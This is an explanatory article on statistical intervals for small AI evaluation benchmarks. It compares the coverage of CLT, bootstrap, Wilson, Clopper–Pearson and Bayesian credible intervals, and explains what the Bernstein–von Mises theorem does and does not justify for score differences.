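# Can Bernstein–von Mises credible intervals replace confidence intervals for score differences in small AI evaluations?

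## Score differences and the two kinds of interval

AI developers and researchers compare models using tests called benchmarks or evaluations. Each test consists of items, which are questions or tasks, and in the simplest case a grader marks each item right or wrong. If one model gets 90% of the items right and another gets 80%, the ten-point gap is only an estimate of the true gap between them, because other questions of the same sort, or a second attempt at the same questions, would have produced a somewhat different result. Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval, a range of plausible values for the true gap, and they have two traditions for building one. Frequentist statistics produces confidence intervals, and Bayesian statistics produces credible intervals.

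Bayesian and frequentist statistics define probability differently, but with a lot of data their intervals usually nearly agree. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions under which this must happen. Many AI evaluations have very little data, though, and with only a few dozen items, the usual confidence interval misses the true score difference more often than its stated confidence level implies. An evaluator might therefore ask whether a credible interval could be used instead, and whether the theorem would justify this.

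### True scores and observed scores

People who run a mathematics benchmark usually want to know how good a model is at problems like those in the benchmark, not just at those particular problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this precise by supposing that the items are random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population". A model's true score is its average over that population, and its observed score is its average over the $n$ items in the benchmark. The score difference to estimate is model A's true score minus model B's.

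Chance affects a benchmark score in two ways. Some items are harder than others, so the score depends on which ones the benchmark happens to contain. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a model can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first data noise and the second prediction noise. Miller writes the score on item $i$ as $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the model's average score on that item over infinitely many attempts and $\epsilon_i$ is the random deviation of a single attempt from that average.

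Data noise is the easier one to forget, because running the same benchmark again does not reveal it. Wang's example has no prediction noise at all: model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, model B gets 52, and both would give the same answers every time. B still has not shown that it is better. On a fresh draw of 100 such questions the number of right answers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$, and a gap of two is nothing unusual. (Wang allows an exception for cases where the particular items are all that anyone cares about, such as a driving test with published questions.)

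The standard error estimates how much an observed score would vary from one such draw to the next. For right-or-wrong items with observed score $\bar s$, it is $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}$, so a model that scores 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points on 30 items and 0.7 points on 3,000. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws has a nearly normal distribution, and a normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The 95% CLT interval, also called the Wald interval, is therefore the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

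### Same items or different items

Suppose that models A and B each attempt the same 30 items once, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 26 | 4 |
| **A wrong** | 0 | 0 |

In the running example, A scores 30 out of 30 and B scores 26 out of 30, an observed difference of $4/30 \approx 0.133$.

Because both models saw the same items, the design is paired, and an evaluator can subtract the scores item by item. The difference $d_i$ is 1 where only A is right, −1 where only B is right, and 0 where the models agree. Items of the first two sorts are discordant items, and here there are four, all in A's favour. The paired CLT interval treats the differences as a single sample:

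$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

With four ones and twenty-six zeros, the sum of squared deviations is about 3.47 and the standard error is about 0.063, so the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.26. Most readers would take an interval that excludes zero as evidence that A is better, but other intervals for the same data include zero.

In an independent design the two models face different items, and nothing can be subtracted item by item. The evaluator works out a standard error for each model separately and combines them:

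$$(\bar s_A - \bar s_B) \pm 1.96\,\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

Wang uses exams to explain the difference between paired and unpaired designs. If A scored 50% on this year's exam and B scored 60% on last year's, B may have had an easier exam. If both took the same exam, its difficulty can't explain the gap, so the ten points are stronger evidence that B is better. Pairing subtracts $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B)/n$ from the variance of the estimated difference, where the covariance measures how far the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. When the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference.

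Pairing doesn't help in the running example. A is right on everything, so its score does not vary from item to item and cannot covary with B's, and both formulas give a standard error of 0.063. Pairing would help if both models failed eight of the 26 items that they had both got right. The differences $d_i$ and the paired interval would stay the same, but the independent formula's standard error would nearly double, to 0.123, because both models would now have middling scores. Its interval would run from −0.11 to 0.37.

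Pairing often gives a useful gain in precision on real benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points to reach the conventional threshold for significance in an unpaired comparison, and by about 8 points in a typical paired one. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also puts intervals on paired differences by default, because comparing models on the same item cancels the noise they share.

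Pairing needs the result for every item, but developers often publish only the average. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, had only published accuracies for the nine models he compared on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, so he had to use an unpaired test. After he corrected for 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Those gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points, so even 14,000 questions are not always enough to rank models.

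### How small current evaluations are

Most tests of difficult, lengthy work are much smaller than that. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) studied ten public benchmarks for AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out a task), with 45 to 607 tasks each. Many tests that researchers were using in late 2026 had fewer than a hundred items.

The smallest is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well a model designs experiments in AI research. It has only eight tasks. Each took about 30 hours to build, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a high-end graphics processor, which makes a set of hundreds of tasks impractical. Each model made six attempts per task. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing than the best human expert to reach the same result, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The top of that interval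 is almost four times the bottom. TasteVal's scores are continuous, so the formulas for right-or-wrong scores do not apply to it directly, but it has the same shortage of items.

School mathematics contests are another source of short tests. According to *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026), the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 problems and the February 2026 HMMT contest has 33. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a study of what models gain from longer reasoning, used only the 30 AIME problems to measure accuracy, the same number as in the running example.

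Benchmarks for agents have slightly more tasks. FrontierCS 2 has 48, and in each one an agent must beat the code released with a computer science paper. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), Mang, Zheng and colleagues ran twelve agents once on every task. The best passed 58%, and a CLT interval around that figure extends about 14 points either way. The test suites in *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents to work in the command line, include Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89 tasks, and Terminal-Bench Hard, with 100.

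A lead on a benchmark as small as Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, which recently grew from 46 tasks to 77, can mean little. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 37 of the 77 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32. Astra leads 24 to 18 on one type of task and trails 13 to 14 on the other, so Astra must have solved at least six tasks that Sol did not, and Sol at least one that Astra did not. If there are no other discordant tasks, which is the assumption most favorable to Astra, the paired CLT interval for the difference runs from just below zero to 0.13. Any further disagreement would widen it.

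Intervals of either kind are still rare in this literature. Arawjo cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. His software does not compute statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would exclude TasteVal, which has eight tasks.

### Priors, posteriors and credible intervals

A Bayesian analysis assigns probabilities to the possible values of an unknown quantity, here a model's true score $\theta$. Before looking at the results, the analyst chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over those values. The likelihood is the probability of the observed results under each possible value of $\theta$. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior, the distribution that describes what the analyst should believe about $\theta$ after the test. A 95% credible interval is a range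 that holds 95% of the posterior probability, and the equal-tailed version leaves 2.5% on either side.

For right-or-wrong items the calculation is short if the prior comes from the Beta family, whose densities are proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. When a model gets $s$ of $n$ independent items right, the likelihood is proportional to $\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}$, and the exponents simply add:

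$$\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}\times\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}=\theta^{a+s-1}(1-\theta)^{b+n-s-1}$$

With a $\mathrm{Beta}(a, b)$ prior and $s$ right answers out of $n$, the posterior is $\mathrm{Beta}(a+s,\; b+n-s)$. Each right answer adds one to the first parameter and each wrong answer adds one to the second, so $a$ and $b$ act as pseudo-counts, or imaginary right and wrong answers from before the test. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on intervals for small language-model evaluations, uses $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$. This prior is flat, meaning that every true score from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the test.

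Model B in the running example has 26 right and 4 wrong, so the flat prior gives a $\mathrm{Beta}(27, 5)$ posterior. Its mean is $27/32 \approx 0.84$, slightly below the observed 0.87, and the equal-tailed 95% interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.95. The CLT interval for the same score runs from 0.74 to 0.99. The prior accounts for 2 of the 32 counts here, enough to pull the interval visibly towards 0.5. With 3,000 items it would account for 2 of 3,002, and its effect would be negligible. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is, roughly, a general version of this observation.

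To get a credible interval for a score difference in an independent design, Bowyer and colleagues draw a few thousand values from each model's posterior, subtract them in pairs, and keep the middle 95% of the differences. A paired design needs a joint prior on both models' results, because if one model fails an item, the other is more likely to fail it too.

### What a 95% interval asserts

Coverage is the usual measure of how well either kind of interval performs. If the true score difference stays fixed and an interval is computed from each of many new sets of 30 items, the method's fixed-truth coverage is the share of those intervals that contain the true difference. A method labeled 95% should reach 95% coverage whatever the true difference is.

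Simulations often report a less demanding measure, prior-averaged coverage. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true scores from a prior distribution, generated 200 artificial datasets for each at several sizes, and counted how often an interval contained the true value across all of them. A method can do well on this average while covering too little at some true values and too much at others.

The 95% in a confidence interval is the coverage of the method. If the central limit theorem held exactly on 30 items, the method that gave 0.01 to 0.26 would produce an interval containing the true difference in 95% of repetitions. That 95% is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true difference, because on the frequentist view the true difference is a fixed number that the interval either contains or does not.

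Anyone who accepts the prior and the likelihood should be 95% sure, given the data, that the true value lies inside a 95% credible interval. This is what most people want to know, and, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, people commonly misread confidence intervals this way. However, a 95% credible interval does not necessarily have 95% fixed-truth coverage. An evaluator who also wants that coverage has to establish it separately, either with a theorem or by checking how the interval performs.

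## Why standard intervals cover too little on few items

For right-or-wrong items, an evaluator can calculate an interval's fixed-truth coverage exactly, without simulation. A model that attempts each of 30 items once can get only 31 different scores, so the evaluator can compute the interval for each score and add up the probabilities of the scores whose intervals contain the true value.

### Thirty items and a true score of 0.95

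Suppose that a model's true score is 0.95 and that its results on the 30 items are independent. It gets exactly $k$ items right with probability

$$\binom{30}{k}\,0.95^{k}\,0.05^{30-k}$$

and the CLT intervals for the likely results are these:

| Items right | Probability | Standard error | CLT interval | Contains 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.215 | 0 | 1.000 to 1.000 | no |
| 29 | 0.339 | 0.033 | 0.902 to 1.031 | yes |
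| 28 | 0.259 | 0.046 | 0.844 to 1.023 | yes |
| 27 | 0.127 | 0.055 | 0.793 to 1.007 | yes |
| 26 | 0.045 | 0.062 | 0.745 to 0.988 | yes |
| 25 | 0.012 | 0.068 | 0.700 to 0.967 | yes |
| 24 or fewer | 0.003 | 0.073 at 24 | ends at 0.943 or lower | no |

When the true score is 0.95 on 30 items, the 95% interval contains it only if the model answers 25 to 29 items correctly. The probability of that is 0.782, so the interval covers the true score about 78% of the time.

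Almost all of the shortfall comes from the top row. A perfect result has probability $0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$, and the formula $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}$ then gives a standard error of zero, as it also does when every item is wrong. Taken literally, an interval from 1 to 1 means that the model never fails. On a real 20-question benchmark of tool use, Bowyer and colleagues found some CLT intervals with zero width and others that extended past the end of the scale.

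The other rows show a milder form of the same fault. With a true score of 0.95, the correct standard error is $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05/30} \approx 0.040$. The evaluator does not know the true score and uses the observed one instead, so the standard error changes with the estimate. It is 0.033 for 29 right answers and 0.068 for 25. The interval around 25 right answers therefore includes a true score almost 12 points away, while the interval around 30 excludes one 5 points away. With the correct standard error, the interval for a perfect result would have extended down to 0.92 and contained the true score.

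### Coverage that jumps

The 78% coverage is for a true score of exactly 0.95, and coverage can be quite different at nearby true scores. On the same 30 items, it is 81% at a true score of 0.900 and 94% at 0.905, because the interval for 29 right answers starts at 0.902 and so contains only the higher of the two. The number of right answers is always a whole number, so coverage jumps by the full probability of a count whenever the true score crosses an end of that count's interval.

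Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the standard interval's coverage for many true proportions and sample sizes and found it erratic well outside the cases that textbooks warn about. With 100 observations, coverage is 95.2% at a true proportion of 0.106 and 91.1% at 0.107. Coverage can also fall as the sample grows. At a true proportion of 0.5, it is 95.1% with 17 observations and 91.9% with 40. At 0.005, it climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 observations, then drops to 79.2% at 592.

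The usual textbook rules don't guarantee adequate coverage. They call the interval safe if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5, or at least 10. With 40 observations and a true score of 0.5, both expected counts are 20, yet coverage is still three points too low. Brown and colleagues also proved that the worst coverage in large samples is at most 87.5% under the rule of 5 and at most 92.6% under the rule of 10. Nobody can check either rule without knowing the true score, because the expected counts depend on it.

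Thirty items are sometimes enough. By the same calculations, coverage on 30 items is 95.7% at a true score of 0.5 and 94.6% at 0.2 (or, by symmetry, 0.8). Coverage is worst when the true score is near 0 or 1, as with strong models on benchmarks that are becoming too easy and weak models on benchmarks that are still too hard. At a true score of 0.995, the CLT interval on 30 items covers only 14% of the time, because a perfect result is by far the most likely. Averaging over all true scores hides these failures. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) gives a mean coverage of 85.1% for 20 observations, although coverage at the edges falls nearly to zero.

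### Skewed scores

The normal distribution is symmetric, and scores near the top of the scale are not. A model with a true score of 0.95 gets 28.5 of 30 items right on average. It can beat that average by only 1.5 items but can fall short of it by many more. The usual measure of this asymmetry is skewness, which for a single right-or-wrong item with true score $\theta$ is

$$\frac{1-2\theta}{\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}}$$

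The skewness of a single right-or-wrong item score is zero at an accuracy of 0.5 and about −4.1 at 0.95. Averaging over $n$ items divides the skewness by $\sqrt n$, so at 0.95 accuracy it is still about −0.75 with 30 items.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, explains how a good interval must handle skewed data. Here the model's rare failures form the long tail. If a benchmark includes too few of them by chance, the average is too high and the standard error is too small. A good interval must therefore extend many of those small standard errors below the average, but the CLT interval extends equally far in both directions.

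The error that skewness causes in these intervals shrinks slowly as data accumulate. For an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2, Hesterberg finds that the ordinary t interval (closely related to the CLT interval) needs about 5,000 observations before its miss rate on each side is within a tenth of the intended 2.5%. The common rule of thumb is 30 observations. Scores on a continuous scale have the same problem. With 1,664 telephone repair times, the t interval was too low 3.5% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%.

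That standard is stricter than the one for total coverage because it applies to each side separately. An interval that misses too often on one side usually misses too rarely on the other, and Brown and colleagues point out that these errors largely cancel in the total. Hesterberg defends the stricter standard on the grounds that almost every finding is one-sided in the end. This seems right for model comparisons, where people want to know which model is better. In the 30-item example, the interval lies entirely above the true score 21.5% of the time and entirely below it 0.3% of the time.

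### What happens to differences

When two models attempt the same items, let $b$ be the number that only A gets right and $c$ the number that only B gets right. The estimated difference is $(b-c)/n$, and the sum of squares in the paired formula simplifies to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2 = b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}$$

Items on which the models agree count only toward $n$, the total number of items. They help show how large the difference could be, but a paired test of whether the models are equally good uses only the items on which they disagree. If the models disagree on four of 30 items, that test has a sample size of four.

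With no discordant items, the paired CLT interval runs from zero to zero. Suppose that A passes everything B passes, plus another 5% of the items in the underlying population. Each $d_i$ is then 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, as in the earlier example but with 0 and 1 swapped. A 30-item benchmark has no discordant items 21% of the time, and the interval covers the true five-point difference only 78% of the time.

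If the two models are equally good, an interval that collapses to zero still covers the true difference. When the first model alone passes 5% of the items and the second alone passes another 5%, the paired interval on 30 items covers the true difference of zero about 97% of the time. Testing the method only on equally good models would therefore not reveal that it covers too little when the models differ.

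In the running example, the CLT interval excludes zero even though the evidence of a difference is weak. All four discordant items favor A. If the models were equally good, each discordant item would be equally likely to favor either one, and all four would favor the same model with probability $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 1/8$.

Independent designs have the same weakness, since a perfect score adds nothing to the combined standard error. If A scores 30 out of 30, the calculation in effect treats A's true score as known to be 1, and all of the uncertainty comes from B. Subtraction helps in less extreme cases. Brown and colleagues say that the interval for a difference between two independent proportions is less troublesome than the interval for one, though it could still be improved. When the two true scores are similar, the skewness of the observed scores mostly cancels. A difference can also take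 many more values than a single score can, so the jumps in coverage are smaller.

### The percentile bootstrap and Student's t

The bootstrap does not assume a normal distribution, but Hesterberg calls it backward to think this makes it well suited to small samples. To build a percentile bootstrap interval, an evaluator draws 30 results at random, with replacement, from the 30 observed ones and averages them. After repeating this thousands of times, the evaluator keeps the middle 95% of the averages.

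If the model got every item right, every bootstrap resample is also 30 out of 30, so the interval again has zero width. At a true score of 0.95, the bootstrap interval contains the true score for the same counts of correct answers as before, 25 to 29, so coverage is again 78.2%. With more resamples, repeated analyses of the same data agree more closely, but the resamples still can't include failures that weren't in the original results.

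Even when the results vary, the percentile interval is slightly too narrow, because the spread of the resampled averages corresponds to dividing by $n$, whereas an unbiased variance estimate divides by $n-1$. It also doesn't account for error in estimating that spread. With skewed data, it extends further towards the long tail, but with only about a third of the asymmetry needed. The bootstrap t, a variant that recomputes the standard error in each resample, did best in Hesterberg's comparisons on exponential data. It too fails on a perfect result, because every resample then has a standard error of zero.

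Student's t interval replaces the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one, 2.045 for 30 observations, to allow for error in the estimated standard deviation. This correction is exact for normally distributed data. On 30 right-or-wrong items with a true score of 0.95, it raises coverage from 78.2% to 78.5%, because the interval for 24 right answers becomes long enough to contain the true score. When all 30 answers are right, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval has zero length with either multiplier and misses the true score.

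### Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

The collapse at a perfect score comes from putting the observed score into the standard-error formula. Edwin Wilson published an interval in 1927 that avoids this step. For each candidate true score $\theta$, it uses the standard error that $\theta$ itself would imply, and it keeps the candidate if

$$|\bar s-\theta| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

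Solving for $\theta$, and writing $z$ for 1.96, gives the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\bar s+\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\bar s(1-\bar s)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

The midpoint of the Wilson interval is the model's score after adding about two right and two wrong answers, which pulls it away from 0 and 1. For a perfect result, the interval runs from $n/(n+z^2)$ to 1, or from 0.886 to 1 on 30 items. If the true score is 0.95, the interval contains it whenever the model gets 27 to 30 items right, so coverage is 93.9%.

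Wilson's method uses the same data, normal approximation and critical value of 1.96 as the CLT interval, and it needs no prior. Changing only the standard error raised coverage from 78% to 94%. Poor coverage on small benchmarks is therefore a good reason to stop using the CLT interval, but it doesn't justify giving up confidence intervals.

The Wilson interval still covers too little at some true scores very close to 0 and 1. At a true score of 0.995 on 30 items, only a perfect result gives an interval that contains the true score, so coverage is 86%. Brown and colleagues show that in large samples the deepest of these dips in coverage reaches 83.8%, and they offer a modified version of the interval that removes the dips.

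The Clopper–Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities directly instead of a normal approximation. It excludes a candidate true score if, under that score, the probability of a result at least as high as the observed one is below 2.5%, or the probability of a result at least as low is. For 30 correct answers out of 30, the lower end solves $\theta^{30} = 0.025$ and is about 0.884. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true score and often gives more. With 30 items and a true score of 0.95, the intervals for 26 to 30 correct answers all contain the true score, so coverage is 98.4%.

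Guaranteeing coverage makes exact intervals longer. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for the extra length and for the extra observations needed to make up for it. Brown and colleagues consider the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative", and for 40 observations or fewer they recommend either Wilson's interval or a credible interval based on the Jeffreys prior, $\mathrm{Beta}(1/2, 1/2)$. Brown, Cai and DasGupta add in *Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion and Asymptotic Expansions* (2002) that the Wilson interval is shorter than the CLT interval except near 0 and 1, so its better coverage elsewhere does not come from extra length.

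In comments on the 2001 paper, George Casella objected to any interval whose coverage falls below its stated level: "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta also preferred too much coverage to too little, and they pointed to newer exact intervals that guarantee at least the stated coverage with less excess than Clopper–Pearson. Brown and colleagues replied that most statistical models are only approximately true, so 95% can reasonably mean "close to 95%". Their reply is somewhat persuasive for AI evaluations, because the guarantee assumes independent items drawn from the population of interest, and few benchmarks meet that assumption exactly.

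For model B in the running example, with 26 right out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 0.70 to 0.95 and the Clopper–Pearson interval from 0.69 to 0.96. Model A's Wilson interval runs from 0.89 to 1. These intervals are for single scores and cannot give a paired interval for the difference. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five language models on 100 orthodontic items, reports Wilson intervals for each model's own rates, or Jeffreys intervals when all the items give the same result, and computes intervals for differences between models from the discordant items.

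## What the Bernstein–von Mises theorem says and assumes

Brown and colleagues recommend the Jeffreys credible interval for small samples because they calculated its coverage and found it good. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem supports credible intervals for a wide class of probability models and priors without requiring coverage calculations, but it describes only what happens as the number of observations grows without limit.

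If the items are independent draws from one source, the probability model is correct, and a few further conditions hold, the posterior for the true score approaches a normal distribution as the number of items grows. Its centre is the estimate a frequentist would report, its standard deviation is the standard error of that estimate, and neither depends on the prior.

### The statement in symbols

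Let $\theta_0$ be the true value and $X_1,\dots,X_n$ the results. The maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta_n$ is the value of $\theta$ that makes the observed results most probable, which for right-or-wrong items is simply the observed score. The Fisher information $I(\theta)$ measures how strongly a single result depends on $\theta$. Formally, it is the variance of the derivative of the result's log-probability with respect to $\theta$, and for one right-or-wrong item it equals $1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$. For a single unknown, the theorem as given in *Semiparametric posterior limits* (2013) is

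$$\sup_{B}\left|\,\Pi(\theta\in B\mid X_1,\dots,X_n)-N\!\left(\hat\theta_n,\tfrac{1}{nI(\theta_0)}\right)\!(B)\right|\;\to\;0$$

where $\Pi(\theta\in B\mid X_1,\dots,X_n)$ is the posterior probability of a set $B$ of possible values, and the second term is the probability of the same set under the normal distribution. The largest gap between the two, over all possible sets, is the total variation distance. If it is 0.01, any range that holds 95% of the posterior holds between 94% and 96% of the normal distribution.

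The convergence is "in probability", which means that with enough items, nearly every dataset gives a posterior close to the normal distribution, though an unusual dataset may not. Dehaene (2019) points out in *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* that the result therefore concerns the typical posterior, not the particular one an analyst has computed.

For right-or-wrong items with a $\mathrm{Beta}(a,b)$ prior, the posterior after $s$ correct answers out of $n$ is $\mathrm{Beta}(a+s,\,b+n-s)$. For any $a$ and $b$, this approaches a normal distribution with mean $s/n$ and variance $\theta_0(1-\theta_0)/n$ as $n$ grows, where $\theta_0$ is the true proportion of correct answers. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) plots an example with $\theta_0 = 0.35$ and a $\mathrm{Beta}(2,2)$ prior. After one observation the posterior still looks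 much like the prior, but it gets closer to the normal curve in the plots for 10, 50 and 10,000 observations.

### From Laplace to Le Cam

Pierre-Simon Laplace proved the theorem for right-or-wrong outcomes in 1774, using a flat prior. According to *Computing Bayes* (2022), he wanted to show that as tickets were drawn from an urn, the posterior for the unknown proportion of white tickets would concentrate on the true value. The Beta probabilities this required were hard to compute, so he approximated the logarithm of the posterior by a quadratic around its peak. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, calls the memoir the first widely read account of "inverse probability", the old name for reasoning from results back to causes.

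Much later, Sergei Bernstein proved a version with an arbitrary prior density, in 1911 according to Dehaene and in 1917 according to *A Bernstein-von Mises Theorem for Generalized Fiducial Distributions* (2024). Richard von Mises published his version in 1931 and, according to *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023), named it the second law of large numbers. *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers* (2013) calls the attribution to Bernstein and von Mises "not quite appropriate", because Laplace's follower Irénée-Jules Bienaymé had extended the result to several unknowns in 1834.

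Joseph Doob gave the first rigorous proof of the theorem in 1949. In 1953 Lucien Le Cam proved a version under the same regularity conditions that make maximum-likelihood estimates approximately normal. According to Fischer (2025), in *Early Highlights in the History of the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, Le Cam apparently also coined the theorem's name.

### Why the posterior becomes normal

Laplace's method still shows why the theorem is true. With $s$ right answers out of $n$, the log-likelihood is $\ell(\theta)=s\log\theta+(n-s)\log(1-\theta)$, and it peaks at $\hat\theta=s/n$. Standard errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so it helps to measure distance from the peak in those units and write $\theta=\hat\theta+h/\sqrt n$. A Taylor expansion then gives

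$$\ell(\theta)=\ell(\hat\theta)-\frac{h^2}{2\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}+\frac{h^3}{3\sqrt n}\left(\frac{1}{\hat\theta^2}-\frac{1}{(1-\hat\theta)^2}\right)+\dots$$

The quadratic term does not depend on $n$, while the cubic term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and later terms shrink faster, so with enough items only the quadratic term matters. The cubic term makes the likelihood lopsided. It is zero when the observed score is 0.5 and grows rapidly as the score approaches 0 or 1.

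The prior has less effect as the number of items grows because the plausible values of $\theta$ lie in an ever narrower region, over which a continuous prior is almost constant. A constant factor does not affect the posterior because normalization cancels it. For example, take a model that scores 80% and a $\mathrm{Beta}(2,2)$ prior. With 3,000 items, the region within two standard errors of the score runs from 0.785 to 0.815, and the prior density falls by about a tenth across it. With 30 items, the region runs from 0.65 to 0.95, and the density falls by more than three quarters.

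Both approximations hold only near the peak, so the posterior must also have almost no probability elsewhere. A Beta posterior meets this condition because its variance is always below $1/(4n)$. The posterior density of $h$ is then nearly proportional to $\exp\{-h^2/[2\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)]\}$, which is a normal density with variance $\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)$. Converting back to $\theta$ divides the variance by $n$.

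*The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains the general theorem by the same route: a quadratic log-likelihood, a locally flat prior and a concentrated posterior. For other probability models, a condition called local asymptotic normality takes the place of the Taylor expansion. Writing $L_n$ for the likelihood, it requires that

$$\log\frac{L_n(\theta_0+h/\sqrt n)}{L_n(\theta_0)}=h\,G_n-\tfrac12h^2I(\theta_0)+(\text{a term that vanishes})$$

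where $G_n$ depends on the data and is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance $I(\theta_0)$. Here $h$ measures distance from the true value instead of from the peak. With a flat prior, completing the square gives $h$ a normal posterior with mean $G_n/I(\theta_0)$ and variance $1/I(\theta_0)$. From one dataset to the next, that mean itself varies, and its variance is also $1/I(\theta_0)$. The posterior from a single dataset is therefore as wide as the spread of estimates over many datasets. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, identifies this match as the reason that Bayesian inference is efficient by frequentist standards when the model is correct.

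### What follows for intervals

If the posterior is nearly normal, its middle 95% runs approximately from

$$\hat\theta_n-\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{nI(\theta_0)}}\quad\text{to}\quad\hat\theta_n+\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{nI(\theta_0)}}$$

This range contains the true value whenever the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of it, which happens 95% of the time in large samples. The credible interval's coverage, with the true value held fixed, therefore approaches 95%. Castillo (2024) adds in *Bayesian nonparametric statistics* that no other method gives shorter intervals in the limit.

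The proof needs total variation distance because the endpoints of a credible interval depend on the data. This distance bounds the difference between the posterior and normal probabilities of every set at once, including sets chosen after seeing the results. Agreement only on the probability below each fixed threshold would not be enough.

For right-or-wrong items, $1/\sqrt{nI(\theta_0)}$ is $\sqrt{\theta_0(1-\theta_0)/n}$. Substituting the observed score for the unknown $\theta_0$ gives the CLT interval, so the credible interval converges to the CLT interval as $n$ grows. This is a problem for anyone who wants to invoke the theorem on a small benchmark. With 30 items and a true score of 0.95, a credible interval that had already converged would have the CLT interval's 78% coverage. A credible interval with better coverage must still differ from the CLT interval, and something other than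 the theorem must explain its coverage.

The Wilson interval also approaches the CLT interval as the number of items grows, so the theorem is no reason to prefer a credible interval to a Wilson interval.

### From one score to a score difference

In an independent design, the result extends to score differences because each model's true score has its own nearly normal posterior, and the difference between two independent normal quantities is also normal, with a variance equal to the sum of their variances. As the sample grows, the credible interval for the difference therefore approaches the independent CLT interval.

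Analyzing a paired design requires the table of joint outcomes. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both models get a random item right, $p_{10}$ that only A does, $p_{01}$ that only B does, and $p_{00}$ that neither does. A's true score is $p_{11}+p_{10}$ and B's is $p_{11}+p_{01}$, so the score difference is $\delta=p_{10}-p_{01}$. The four probabilities sum to 1, which leaves three unknowns. The usual prior is the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two categories and works the same way, with one pseudo-count per cell. Bowyer and colleagues use a flat Dirichlet prior for a different four-cell table, which counts a classifier's true and false positives and negatives.

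Boucheron and Gassiat (2009), in *A Bernstein-Von Mises Theorem for discrete probability distributions*, give the inverse of the Fisher information for tables of this kind. In the limit, $n$ times the posterior variance of a cell probability $p_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$, and $n$ times the covariance of two cells is $-p_ip_j$. For the difference between two cells, this gives

$$n\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta)\approx p_{10}(1-p_{10})+p_{01}(1-p_{01})+2p_{10}p_{01}=p_{10}+p_{01}-(p_{10}-p_{01})^2$$

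Replacing $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ with the observed shares $b/n$ and $c/n$ of discordant items gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\delta)\approx\frac{1}{n^2}\left[b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\right]$$

The bracket is the sum of squares from the paired CLT formula, which divides it by $n(n-1)$ instead of $n^2$. In the running example, with $b=4$ and $c=0$, the standard error is 0.062 by this formula and 0.063 by the paired CLT formula. So for paired comparisons, the credible interval converges to the paired CLT interval.

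Castillo also proves a version for any function of the model's parameters that is nearly linear close to the true value. A difference is exactly linear, so it adds no approximation error, whereas an odds ratio is approximately linear only over short distances and does add some.

### The conditions in benchmark terms

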